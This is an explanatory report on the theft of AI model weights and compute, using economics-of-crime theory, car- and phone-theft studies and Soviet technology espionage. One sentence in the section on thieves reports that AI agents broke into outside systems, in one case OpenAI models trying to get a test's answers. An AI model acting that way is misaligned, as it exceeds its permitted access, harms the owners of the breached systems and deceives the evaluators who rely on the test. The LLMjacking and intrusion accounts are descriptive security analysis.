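# Theft of AI model weights and computing power: security, deterrence and how far the economics of crime explains it

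## What can be stolen from an AI developer, and what has been

Thieves can target two assets that an AI company cannot work without, model weights and computing power. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Computing power, or compute, consists of chips and servers, or paid access to someone else's. Companies that build frontier models (models among the most capable at their time), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have the most to lose.

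Governments and security researchers worry mainly about the theft of model weights, but as far as is publicly known, criminals have so far mainly stolen computing power. People who study the subject disagree about why, and about whether better security, stiffer penalties or reducing what the stolen goods can earn would stop either kind of theft.

### The weights and the file that holds them

A language model turns text into numbers, puts those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights, which engineers also call parameters, are mostly the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time, over weeks or months on thousands of chips, until the output is good. The developer ends up with a set of files full of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader.

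The program that does the multiplying is short by comparison, and free versions exist. Developers spend the money on producing the numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief who copies the file gets the product of that spending and can also remove the safeguards. *Exfiltration* means moving data out of a protected system without permission. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats exfiltration of a model as worse than misuse inside the company, because it takes the model entirely out of the developer's control.

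The size of the file follows from the number of parameters and the number of bits that store each one. A byte is eight bits, so:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up a trillion bytes, or one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized portable drive. At 16 bits it would take up two terabytes, and at 4 bits, which loses some accuracy, half a terabyte. The trillion is only a round number, because developers of closed frontier models mostly don't disclose their parameter counts.

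Encryption mostly protects a file of weights that sits unused on a disk. But a model earns money only while it answers questions, and to produce each fragment of a word the chips have to multiply by the unencrypted weights. Methods of computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for models of this size. So the weights have to be readable wherever the model runs.

The weights of a widely used model are held in many places. An AI chip has roughly 80 to 300 gigabytes of memory, so one working copy of a one-terabyte model takes up at least four of the newest chips, or thirteen of the older ones. A popular product needs many working copies, some of them in data centres that belong to other companies. The more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked hardware protection for weights and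 other sensitive components while they are in use fourth among the most important tasks in AI security.

### How thieves take compute

The simplest way to steal computing power is to take the hardware from a lorry or a warehouse. A buyer can also divert chips by ordering them for a permitted destination and sending them on to a forbidden one.

Other thieves steal computing power by running their own programs on a victim's machines. In March 2024 Ferra.ru's *Крупнейшая ИИ-платформа подверглась атаке* reported that intruders had broken into thousands of servers through Ray, a program that spreads AI work over many machines, and installed software to mine cryptocurrency. Ray's control panel did not require a login by default. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a flaw, because it intended Ray to be used inside a protected network. An intruder who hijacks a server can also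 reach whatever else is on it. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that in October 2026 an intruder used an outside cloud provider to get into Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies. The intruder ran an unauthorised job on the company's development machines and gained access to customers' data in the process.

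Paid access is even easier to steal. A customer of an AI company identifies itself with a key, a long string of characters, and anyone who has the key can use the account. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) describes how an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left such a key in public view on the code-sharing site GitHub. The key gave access to at least 60 private or specially adapted models, some of them apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla, and it still worked almost two months after a security firm first alerted the employee. It is unclear whether any outsider used it. Criminals who use other people's keys, a practice called LLMjacking, have run up more than $100,000 in charges to a single victim in one day, according to the Google investigators whom Greig quotes.

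The owner of a stolen chip notices that it is missing and may get it back. The owner of a hijacked server can remove the intruder, and the owner of a stolen key can cancel it. The owner of a copied file can't end the loss in any of these ways.

| What the thief takes | What the owner is left with | How the loss can end | Can the thief copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | A gap where the goods were | Someone finds and returns them | No |
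| The use of hijacked servers | The machines, with less capacity to spare | The owner evicts the intruder | No |
| Paid access through a stolen key | The account, and the bill | The owner cancels the key | The key, yes, but every copy dies with it |
| Weights | The original file, unchanged | It does not end | Yes, at almost no cost |

Economists call a good non-rival if one party can take and use it without depriving another of it, as with a recipe. Model weights are non-rival, so an owner whose weights are stolen loses only exclusive possession of them. Chips are rival, like a loaf of bread, because taking them deprives the owner of them. This also matters for the theft of weights, since a terabyte of weights is useless to a thief who has no compute to run them on.

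The owner also cannot undo the copying. Bengio and colleagues point out that when a developer has published weights on purpose, hosting sites can remove the files, which deters casual users, but anyone determined can find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. The owner of stolen weights is in an even worse position if the thief keeps them private, because there is no hosting site to complain to.

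### The public record

Weights have escaped from their developers at least twice, and neither time did anyone need to break in.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, and sent the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later a download link appeared on the message board 4chan. The leak seems to have come from someone Meta had approved. By the formula above, the largest model was 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A hobbyist could download that overnight, and many did. Meta asked hosting sites to remove copies, but they kept circulating.

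The other case concerns Mistral, a French developer. At the end of January 2024, an anonymous account posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's own models. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise its own file. A watermark may help to identify who leaked a file, but it does not help to recover it.

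Whether the two leaks count as thefts depends on the definition of theft. Bengio and colleagues found "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft" as of December 2025, which is consistent with the leaks only if theft means taking a file one never had permission to hold.

A year later, the sentence needs a qualification because of an intrusion at Fireworks, in which someone misused the company's internal credentials. Fireworks discovered the intrusion in early October 2026 and gave its customers more details on 9 November. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Two Chinese-language reports, 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026) and 林's *警惕AI資安風險* (2026), say more specifically that the intruders reached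 the weights of unfinished models.

A hosting firm has confirmed that intruders accessed model weights it held, but this is a small exception. The models were unfinished and belonged to the firm's customers, and it is unclear whether the intruders took whole files or only opened them. According to 杨, the intruders were a criminal gang looking for access keys to resell, so they may have reached the weights only because they were stored near the keys. The December 2025 finding that no developer has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier model weights still appears to hold in December 2026.

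Some thefts may go undetected, because copying a file leaves the original in place. A developer learns of the theft only if it catches the copying in its own records or the copy turns up somewhere. The LLaMA and miqu leaks became public because the leakers published the files, which a thief who wants a model for private use will not do. Even a victim that investigates can be wrong for weeks. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) still reported on 7 November that Fireworks had found no evidence of access to models, two days before Fireworks announced the opposite.

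Victims who do know of a theft also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked trusted channels for sharing incident reports second in importance among the field's tasks, which suggests that such channels do not yet work well. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for a firm that sells security services to AI laboratories. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how researchers from Wiz, a cloud-security firm, broke into three platforms that host AI models, including Hugging Face, and reached customers' confidential models and data. The researchers told the platforms what they had found, which a spy would not have done.

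The absence of any publicly known theft of a frontier model is stronger evidence that none has happened if a theft would probably have become public. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that a given sort of thief has copied a frontier model, and that such a theft would have become public by now with probability *d*. Having heard of no theft, that person should lower the 20 per cent to 0.2(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − 0.2*d*), which is about 2 per cent if *d* is 90 per cent and about 18 per cent if *d* is 10 per cent. The starting figure is invented, but the contrast does not depend on it. Criminals would have to advertise a stolen model to sell it, so *d* is probably high for them. It is probably low for a state's intelligence service. The absence of known thefts is therefore fair evidence that no black market in frontier models exists, but poor evidence that no government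 has a stolen copy.

### The thieves

The best-documented attackers are criminals, who mostly want something they can use or resell quickly. Wiz counted at least 14 AI platforms that reported security incidents between the start of October and early November 2026, according to Infobae. Several of the incidents involved stolen keys to AI models.

Insiders have an advantage over outsiders because they already have physical access to a developer's offices. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an engineer at OpenAI with hiding a recording device in a company conference room. The charge is still an allegation, and OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights (The Times of Israel, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room*, 2026).

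Rival firms may not need to steal a model's weights to copy its capabilities. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that US agencies accuse AI companies based in China of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

Officials worry most about theft by states. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026, former officials said US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). In December the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a Greek summary, Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, the newspaper's sources placed both companies at or just below the third of five levels on a security scale by RAND, an American research organisation. Protection at that level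 is good enough against ordinary attacks, but not against espionage by a technically advanced state. Anthropic answered that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems (Khaleej Times, 2026, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*).

These groups overlap, since a state can recruit an insider or buy from a criminal. RAND therefore sorts attackers by capability into five classes, from amateurs to the top operations of the most capable states. Some intruders in 2026 were AI agents, which broke into outside systems with no prospective buyer. In the case Fortune (2026) described, OpenAI's models were trying to get the answers to a test.

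There are five competing views on what drives these thefts and what could stop them. On the economic view, thieves weigh what the goods will sell for against the risk of getting caught, so theft rises when prices rise and falls when arrest becomes more likely. On the espionage view, a state steals the technology that others refuse to sell it, whatever the market price. On the protection view, a developer can stop a thief by building defences to match that thief's abilities. Supporters of punishment would deter theft by penalising thieves and any states behind them. Others think that protection against the most capable states would be so expensive, and would slow a developer down so much, that the developer should accept part of the risk.

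## The economic view: theft follows profit and risk

Economists who study crime treat theft as a choice, like the choice of a job. Supporters of this view claim that a change in the rewards or risks would change whether some people steal, though not necessarily everyone, and that there are enough of these people to affect the amount of theft. A government could then reduce theft by making stolen goods harder to sell or arrest more likely, without having to reform thieves.

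### The thief's calculation

The modern version of the argument comes from the American economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that dates from 1968, wrote that some people become criminals "because their benefits and costs differ" from those of other people, and that their basic motives are the same. In his model a person offends if

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y) > the utility of not offending

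Here *p* is the chance of punishment, *Y* is the gain from the crime and *f* is the punishment, expressed as a sum of money. *U*, for utility, measures how much a given sum matters to the person. The offender ends up with the gain minus the punishment with probability *p*, and with the whole gain otherwise. Becker expresses a prison sentence in money by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value the prisoner puts on freedom. The same sentence therefore costs a well-paid engineer more than it costs an unemployed burglar.

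The formula is simpler for a risk-neutral thief, who cares only about the average outcome and so values a 10 per cent chance of $1,000 at $100. If the alternative to stealing is worth nothing, theft pays as long as *Y* is larger than *pf*, which means *p* is below *Y* ÷ *f*.

Suppose a thief can steal goods worth $100,000 and sell them for 30 per cent of their value to a fence, a dealer who knowingly buys stolen goods to resell them. The thief gains $30,000. If the punishment is equivalent to losing $600,000, theft is profitable on average when the chance of punishment is below 30,000 ÷ 600,000, or 5 per cent.

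| What changes | Thief's gain | Penalty | Theft pays while the chance of punishment is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $30,000 | $600,000 | 5% |
| The market price of the goods doubles | $60,000 | $600,000 | 10% |
| The fence pays 10% instead of 30% | $10,000 | $600,000 | 1.7% |
| The penalty doubles | $30,000 | $1,200,000 | 2.5% |
| The goods stop working before the thief can sell them | $0 | $600,000 | Theft never pays |

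A change in *p* changes the thief's expected profit but not the break-even point. At a 3 per cent chance of punishment, the thief makes $12,000 on average, which is the $30,000 gain less 3 per cent of $600,000. At 6 per cent, which is past the break-even point, the thief loses $6,000 on average.

Most thieves could also do something else with their time. Isaac Ehrlich, another economist, extended Becker's model in 1973 to people who divide their working hours between legal and illegal activities. Draca, Koutmeridis and Machin (2019), in *The Changing Returns to Crime*, use a simple version of this choice, in which theft pays if

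(1 − p)Y − pf > W

where *W* is what the thief could earn legally. This version also assumes that a thief who gets caught loses the goods, whereas Becker's formula lets the thief keep them. In the example that hardly matters, because it only lowers the break-even chance from 5 to 4.8 per cent. The legal wage matters much more. If the thief could earn $12,000 honestly in the time the theft takes, the break-even chance falls to 2.9 per cent.

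So far nothing in the model stops every thief from going after the same goods. Draca and colleagues therefore assume that *p* rises with the number of thefts, because the easy opportunities run out. If *p* equals *kC*, where *C* is the number of thefts and *k* is a constant, thieves keep stealing until theft is no better than legal work, which happens when

C = (Y − W) ÷ [k(Y + f)]

A higher resale price then means more thefts, though not an unlimited number. Under the formula, thieves with decent legal options also respond more strongly to prices. If the thief in the example could earn $10,000 honestly, a 10 per cent rise in the gain from theft would raise the number of thefts by about 14 per cent, compared with about 9.5 per cent if the thief had no legal alternative.

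### The market for stolen goods

In the example, the thief sells goods worth $100,000 for $30,000. Fences can pay so little because they take on some of the risk of arrest, and because a thief with a van full of servers can't easily look for a better offer. Fences also make it possible to steal far more than a thief could use.

People noticed this long before Becker. Patrick Colquhoun, a London magistrate, argued in the 1790s that there would be no thieves if there were no receivers of stolen goods, and he wanted the government to license the trades that handled them. In 1935 the American legal scholar Jerome Hall complained that the law treated a professional dealer in stolen goods much like someone who buys a single stolen item for personal use. Hall thought the police should concentrate on the professionals, because these dealers kept thieves in business.

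In the 1990s, the British criminologist Mike Sutton turned the idea into a programme for the police that he called the market reduction approach. The police first find out how local thieves sell their goods, whether to shops, through friends or door to door. Then they try to make selling and buying riskier, for example by inspecting second-hand shops, getting dealers to ask sellers for identification and warning the public about bargains that may be stolen.

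There is little evidence that making stolen goods harder to sell reduces theft. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, paid for trials of this approach in Kent and Greater Manchester, and the evaluation it published in 2004 found no clear effect on theft. But the police had carried out only parts of the plan, so the trials were a poor test of it. The evidence from scrap metal is somewhat stronger. From 2012, dealers in England and Wales could no longer pay cash for scrap, and the police began to check sellers' identities. Metal theft then fell by more than the drop in metal prices could explain, according to a later Home Office analysis. The economist Rocco d'Este found that when gold prices rose in the 2000s, burglary increased more in US counties that already had many pawnshops, as one would expect if thieves need somewhere to sell.

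Price and a buyer still don't explain why thieves take phones and leave refrigerators. In 1999 the criminologist Ronald Clarke listed six properties of what he called hot products, the goods that thieves take most often. Their initials spell CRAVED:

- **Concealable.** The thief can hide the goods, or the owner is slow to notice that they are gone. Cash passes this test and a painting from a museum wall fails it.
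- **Removable.** The thief can carry or drive the goods away, as with a laptop or a car.
- **Available.** There are plenty of them, in places that thieves can reach. When a new gadget becomes popular, thieves soon come across it everywhere.
- **Valuable.** The goods are worth something to the thief, which can differ from their price in a shop.
- **Enjoyable.** They are pleasant to own or use, which helps to explain why burglars prefer spirits and music players to equally expensive kitchen equipment.
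- **Disposable.** The thief can sell them quickly. Clarke thought that this might matter most to people who steal often.

### Whether London's thieves follow prices

Draca and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of whether theft follows prices. The Metropolitan Police record what thieves take in each burglary, robbery and other theft in London, using about 200 categories of goods. The researchers matched 44 of these categories to monthly shop prices from January 2002 to December 2012. They then compared each category with itself over time, after removing seasonal patterns and changes that affected all goods at once. A ring differs from a bicycle in many ways besides price, but most of those differences stay the same from month to month, so they don't distort this comparison.

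One study estimated the price elasticity of theft, the percentage change in thefts of a good when its price rises by 1 per cent. The estimate was 0.35, so a 10 per cent rise in a good's price went with about 3.5 per cent more thefts of it. Most of the change came within three months. This makes it harder to attribute the change to another factor, such as owners buying better locks, because people don't usually change their locks that fast.

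Victims may be more likely to report a theft when the stolen item is expensive, which could distort the result. Draca and colleagues checked this with the British Crime Survey, which also covers crimes that victims did not report to the police. For 21 kinds of goods in the survey, the elasticity was 0.42 for reported thefts and 0.52 for all thefts, so the result does not seem to depend on reporting.

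Metal thefts responded much more strongly to price. The elasticity was 1.49 for all metals and 1.81 for copper, so a 10 per cent rise in the price of copper led to about 18 per cent more copper thefts. The evidence for cause and effect is also better here, because world markets set metal prices and London's thieves and householders can't influence them. Copper is close to ideal for a thief because it doesn't go out of fashion, melting it removes any sign of its origin, and scrap dealers paid close to the market price for it. The shop price of a camera is a much worse guide to what a thief would get for it.

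Thefts of all kinds of goods fell by 35 per cent over the period, but Draca and colleagues attribute only 10 to 15 per cent of that fall to changes in prices. The study also left out nearly half of the items in the police records, such as credit cards and personal documents, because they had no market price to match. This omission matters for AI because a stolen key to an AI account is more like a stolen credit card than a stolen bicycle.

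### Trackers, immobilisers and phone locks

Some of the best evidence on risk comes from car theft. LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. Cars with LoJack have no sticker saying so, so a thief can't tell which ones have it.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied how car theft changed as the LoJack tracking device spread through American cities. The US National Bureau of Economic Research summarised their working paper in *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997). The police recovered 95 per cent of stolen cars with the device, compared with roughly 60 per cent overall, and made arrests three times as often. In Los Angeles the signals also led them to 53 "chop shops", where thieves took cars apart to sell the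 pieces. So the device raised the chance of arrest, reduced thieves' takings and closed some of their outlets.

After LoJack arrived, car theft fell by 50 per cent in Boston, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles. These are before-and-after figures, and car theft was falling in many American cities in the 1990s anyway, so Ayres and Levitt's estimate that every three devices in a central city prevented one theft a year is more informative. Other kinds of crime hardly changed. Buyers of the device got less than 10 per cent of the total benefit, because it made thieves warier of every car in the area.

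That benefit to other people depended on secrecy. In Mexico, Ford put LoJack into certain models in four states and advertised the fact, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records to compare theft before and after. The risk of theft for the protected cars fell by 48 per cent, which meant about 119 fewer thefts a year. But thieves took about 22 more cars of the same models in states where LoJack did not operate, offsetting 18 per cent of the gain. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear rise for other models, which makes sense if buyers wanted parts for particular cars.

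An immobiliser makes the theft itself harder by blocking a car's electrical circuits unless the right key is in the ignition. European Union rules required one in every new car from October 1998. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, van Ours and Vollaard (2013) studied 24 car models in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008. Manufacturers added the device to different models in different years, so the researchers could separate its effect from those of a car's age and the general trend in car theft. Theft of cars with an immobiliser was 72 per cent lower. Theft of older cars without one was 26 per cent higher, although that estimate is imprecise. The researchers concluded that the device had cut overall car theft by about half.

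The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the net reduction at 40 per cent. Preventing one theft meant fitting 34 cars with a €50 device, for a total of €1,700, which is far less than a stolen car usually costs its owner and everyone else. The device lost some of its advantage after about ten years, when thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. This took preparation and technical knowledge, so it was more useful to professionals than to teenage joyriders.

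Phone locks are meant to make a stolen phone useless, though the phone is as easy to steal as before. In September 2013 Apple introduced Activation Lock, which prevents anyone from setting up a stolen iPhone without its owner's password. Officials reported in early 2015 that iPhone thefts over the following year had fallen by 40 per cent in San Francisco and 25 per cent in New York, and that smartphone theft in London had halved. These police counts had no proper comparison group, so they are much weaker evidence than the studies of cars. But an earlier comparison by New York's attorney general supports the idea that the lock contributed to the fall. In the first months of 2014 robberies of Apple products in the city fell, while robberies of Samsung products, which mostly lacked a similar lock at the time, rose sharply.

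Phone theft in London later rose again. The police traced many of the phones to Hong Kong and mainland China, where dealers could sell them for parts or to customers on networks that did not block them. A lock reduces theft only if the phone is useless to its eventual buyers, some of whom may be far from where it was stolen.

### Certainty and severity of punishment

For a risk-neutral thief, only the product *pf* matters, so halving the chance of punishment and doubling the penalty leaves deterrence unchanged. A government could therefore save a lot of money by catching very few thieves and punishing them very harshly. Becker noticed this implication and thought it might help to explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with a low chance of conviction.

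The evidence since then is against it. In *Deterrence*, a review of the research, the American criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of apprehension deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. His conclusion is narrower than the traditional claim about the certainty of punishment, because it concerns only the chance of getting caught. Becker's *p* combines that chance with the chance that a court then convicts. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises an essay Nagin wrote in 2013, adds that even draconian punishment is ineffective when criminals think they have only a slim chance of getting caught.

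The economic view can accommodate this if the model includes a further assumption. Becker's own explanation was that offenders like risk. A 3 per cent chance of losing $600,000 and a 6 per cent chance of losing $300,000 both carry an average loss of $18,000, but someone who enjoys a gamble will prefer the rarer, larger loss. A higher chance of capture will therefore deter that person more than a proportionally longer sentence. A simpler explanation is that thieves care less about the distant future. If they give little weight today to the tenth year of a prison sentence, doubling a ten-year sentence falls far short of doubling *f*. Very harsh penalties can also make judges and juries reluctant to convict, in which case raising *f* lowers *p*.

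### Objections to the economic view

The economic view can hold even if many thieves don't calculate. If a third of them follow prices and the rest act on impulse, total theft will still rise with prices, only less steeply. An elasticity of 0.35 is therefore compatible with a lot of impulsive theft. Critics say that many thieves are drunk, desperate, teenagers or showing off to friends, and this is true of a good deal of crime. Draca and colleagues also warn that their results apply only to property crime and that incentives seem to have weaker effects on violence. But impulse can't fully explain the theft of copper cable from railway lines, because the thief has to bring tools and know a scrap dealer.

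Thieves also know little about their chances of arrest. The economist Lance Lochner found in 2007 that young Americans' beliefs about those chances bore little relation to local arrest rates, although people did adjust their beliefs after committing a crime and either getting away with it or being arrested. Becker answered this kind of objection by saying that his approach does not assume "perfect knowledge, lightning-fast calculation" or the other caricatures of economic theory. That is a fair reply, but a policy that raises the real chance of arrest still deters nobody until thieves hear about it. By contrast, a thief learns what a stolen watch is worth whenever a fence makes an offer, which may be why theft in London reacted to prices so quickly.

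When one target gets harder, some thieves move to another, as the older Dutch cars and the Samsung phones suggest, but in every study that measured this well, they shifted only part of their activity. A new target takes new skills and contacts, and the thief presumably had a reason to prefer the old one. A 2009 review by Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers of about a hundred evaluations of local crime prevention found that crime moved elsewhere in roughly a quarter of the observations, and that nearby places benefited about as often. Nearby homes may have benefited in the Netherlands, where builders had to fit burglary-proof windows and doors to new homes from 1999. Van Ours and Vollaard, in *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?*, estimated that this cut burglary in the new homes from 1.1 to 0.8 per cent a year, and burglars seemed to avoid the older houses next to them as well.

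The most damaging objection to Becker's model is that *Y*, its term for the gain from a crime, includes psychic income such as excitement or revenge. The model can therefore explain any theft, even of something worthless, by assuming that the thief enjoyed it enough. The economic view is worth testing when it makes the narrower claim that thefts follow things an outsider can measure, such as resale prices, arrest rates and whether the stolen goods still work.

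### Predictions for AI

If the economic view applies to AI, thefts of chips and access keys should rise within a few months of a rise in the price they fetch. Based on the London results, a 10 per cent price increase would raise thefts by between 3.5 per cent, the figure for ordinary goods, and 18 per cent, the figure for copper. Chips of the same model are interchangeable, like copper, but they carry serial numbers that thieves can't melt off without ruining the chip, so a figure between the two seems most likely. The relevant price is what a thief can get, which may be very different from the manufacturer's list price in a country where buyers can't order chips legally. If that price doubled and thefts stayed flat for a year, with no improvement in security to explain it, there would be good reason to doubt the view.

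The economic view also predicts that criminals will leave alone what they can't sell. Frontier weights do well on several of Clarke's tests, since they are enormously valuable, a thief can easily hide a copy and the owner may never notice the theft. But few criminals have the chips to run such a model, and selling one would require a buyer who could check that the file was genuine. That buyer could then make copies and undercut the seller. The view therefore predicts that an intruder who can reach both access keys and weights will sell the keys. The intrusion at Fireworks fits this prediction, because the gang reportedly came for keys even though it also reached the weights of unfinished models, but one case is weak evidence. The appearance of a regular buyer for stolen weights would allow a better test, because attempts to steal them should then increase even if security stayed the same.

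Thefts should fall when owners can disable what was stolen. A key that its owner cancels within minutes is worth very little, so if AI companies cancelled keys faster, both the black-market price and the number of thefts should drop. Because some thieves would move to slower companies, a fair test has to count thefts across the whole industry. Thefts of chips should also fall if the chips needed regular permission from the manufacturer to run, provided that buyers abroad couldn't get round the lock as they did with London's phones. Companies have no comparable way to disable stolen weights.

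These predictions all concern people who steal to sell, or who at least fear arrest. A state that steals a model for its own use doesn't need to find a buyer and doesn't expect arrests. The economic view explains little about this kind of theft, though it does imply that a state willing to pay criminals for weights would become the buyer they otherwise lack.

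## The espionage view: a state takes what it cannot buy

People who regard AI theft as espionage think the economic view leaves out the most dangerous thieves, the intelligence services of states that can't buy the technology they want. Most terms in Becker's model change or drop out when such a service is the thief.

### Becker's terms when the thief is a state

A burglar gains roughly what a fence will pay, whereas a state that steals a model gains the help it gives codebreakers or weapons designers and the time it saves them. These benefits have no market price, so two governments could value the same model very differently and outsiders couldn't tell.

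Officers who work from their own country face a close to zero chance of punishment, because they are following orders and their government won't hand them over. US prosecutors have charged foreign officers by name since 2014, but hardly any have stood trial. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese officer who was after American jet-engine technology, stood trial only because he travelled to Belgium in 2018 to meet a source. A US court sentenced him to 20 years, and he went home in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

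A burglar also has to cover his costs from what he sells. An intelligence service gets its budget from taxpayers and can spend years on one target without earning anything. The burglar could do honest work instead of stealing, whereas the state could buy the technology or develop it at home. If nobody will sell it, the only alternative to stealing is development, which is slow and expensive.

A state also does not need a fence, because the thief and the user belong to the same government or one commissions the other. A state that uses what it steals therefore gets its full value, since no fence takes a share.

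Without punishment or resale, a risk-neutral state should attempt a theft if

qV > c

where *V* is what the model is worth to the state, *q* is the chance that the attempt succeeds and *c* is what the attempt costs. If a model would save a state $500 million and an attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the attempt is worth up to $5 million. The black-market price of a model has no place in this calculation. Police can therefore shut down every dealer in stolen weights, or the price can collapse, and the state will have just as much reason to try.

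A failed attempt costs the state little beyond *c*, so it can try again. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and 87 per cent after 200. Treating the attempts as independent is too simple, because a developer that notices a failed attempt can close the gap it exposed. But one success is enough, since a copied file can serve every agency and company in the country, whereas a chip thief has to steal again to get more chips. The advantage ends when the model becomes outdated, and the more widely the state shares its copy, the more likely the owner is to hear about it.

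A weakness of this argument is that *V* is as hard to observe as the psychic income in Becker's model, so a supporter of the espionage view can explain any theft by saying that the state must have wanted the thing very badly. It would help to know what officials thought a theft was worth before they ordered it, and records of this exist for one country.

### Moscow's shopping list

The Soviet Union ran the best-documented programme of this kind. Weiss describes in *The Farewell Dossier* how French intelligence obtained its papers in 1981 through Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer in Directorate T, the part of the KGB that collected foreign science and technology. Vetrov, whom the French code-named Farewell, photographed some 4,000 documents. A long US government paper of September 1985 probably drew on them. Gates (1985), then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, sent copies to his contacts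 and hinted in *LETTER TO (SANITIZED) FROM ROBERT M. GATES* that the agency had written it.

Designers in 12 Soviet industries told the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK in Russian) which Western equipment and documents they wanted. The VPK compiled their requests into lists that gave each item a priority code, a maximum price and the organisation that was to receive it. Some entries also named the Western company or person who had the item. Code A-1 meant the item might solve a problem in making a future weapon, and B-1 meant it would save a lot of time and money in production. The VPK would pay up to 170,000 roubles for memory components for a cruise-missile computer, which three ministries wanted, and up to 4.5 million for an American machine that tested memory chips. It set aside about half a billion roubles a year in total, which American analysts valued at $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing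 power.

The ministries also reported saving a total of 1.4 billion roubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980. Documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter alone supposedly saved 35 million roubles and five years of work.

If the VPK had spent its whole budget, it would have paid about 2.5 billion roubles in those five years to save 1.4 billion. It may well have spent much less, because most requests went unfilled each year, and the savings figure leaves out capital costs. Still, the programme would have been hard to defend on these figures if its only purpose was to save money. The figures make more sense if Moscow was also paying for better weapons and for getting them sooner, as the espionage view would predict.

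The savings figures also come from people with a reason to exaggerate. The American analysts knew that Soviet managers tended to inflate such figures but judged these to be conservative. The Pentagon wanted tighter export controls in 1985 and had no reason to play the threat down.

The accounts differ on how often the collectors succeeded. According to the paper that Gates sent out, they met about a third of the VPK's requirements each year. Weiss writes that Line X, Directorate T's operating arm, had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its own requirements. Both may be right, because unfilled requests stayed on the list. Collectors who filled a third of the remaining requests each year would have filled about 70 per cent after three years.

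According to the CIA's *SOVIET ACQUISITIONS OF WESTERN TECHNOLOGY AND ITS NATIONAL SECURITY IMPLICATIONS* (1982), a Soviet state committee spent scarce foreign currency on legal purchases of Western technology and called in the intelligence services if it couldn't get the technology openly. Until 1980, the Soviet Union legally bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon from Western suppliers. When Western governments restricted the sales, it kept getting silicon through smugglers. The American developers of closed frontier models don't offer their weights for sale abroad, so a foreign state that wants them can't begin by buying them openly.

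### The economist's reply

Much in the same papers also supports the economists' view. A list with priority codes and price limits is a way to decide which thefts are worth the money. Even the KGB had more requests than officers, and if one American company became twice as hard to rob, the list had thousands of other items. The American analysts took the VPK's unfilled requests as a sign that Western security and export controls were having some effect. Those measures didn't discourage demand, though, since requests grew by about 15 per cent a year.

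The economic view explains even better how Moscow got goods it needed in quantity. The VPK mostly wanted single samples and documents, which designers could copy. But Soviet factories also needed production equipment by the hundred, so Moscow ran a separate programme with the help of Western traders. It brought in more than 2,500 major pieces of chip-making equipment between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. More than 300 firms in over 30 countries took part. The traders worked for a commission or a negotiated fee, and Moscow paid well but not outrageously. A trader could ask for more if a job proved riskier than expected, as Becker's model predicts.

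The same split should apply to AI. A state needs only one copy of a model's weights, and its own officers may be able to get it without paying anyone outside the service. But it needs thousands of chips, and for those it depends on smugglers who respond to prices and the risk of prison. So a policy based on the economic view could restrict a state's supply of chips while doing almost nothing to protect weights.

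Officers abroad also run risks that their colleagues at home don't. Vetrov's papers named more than 200 Line X officers in the West. According to Weiss, Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 officers and sources, and the KGB's technology collection in Europe collapsed.

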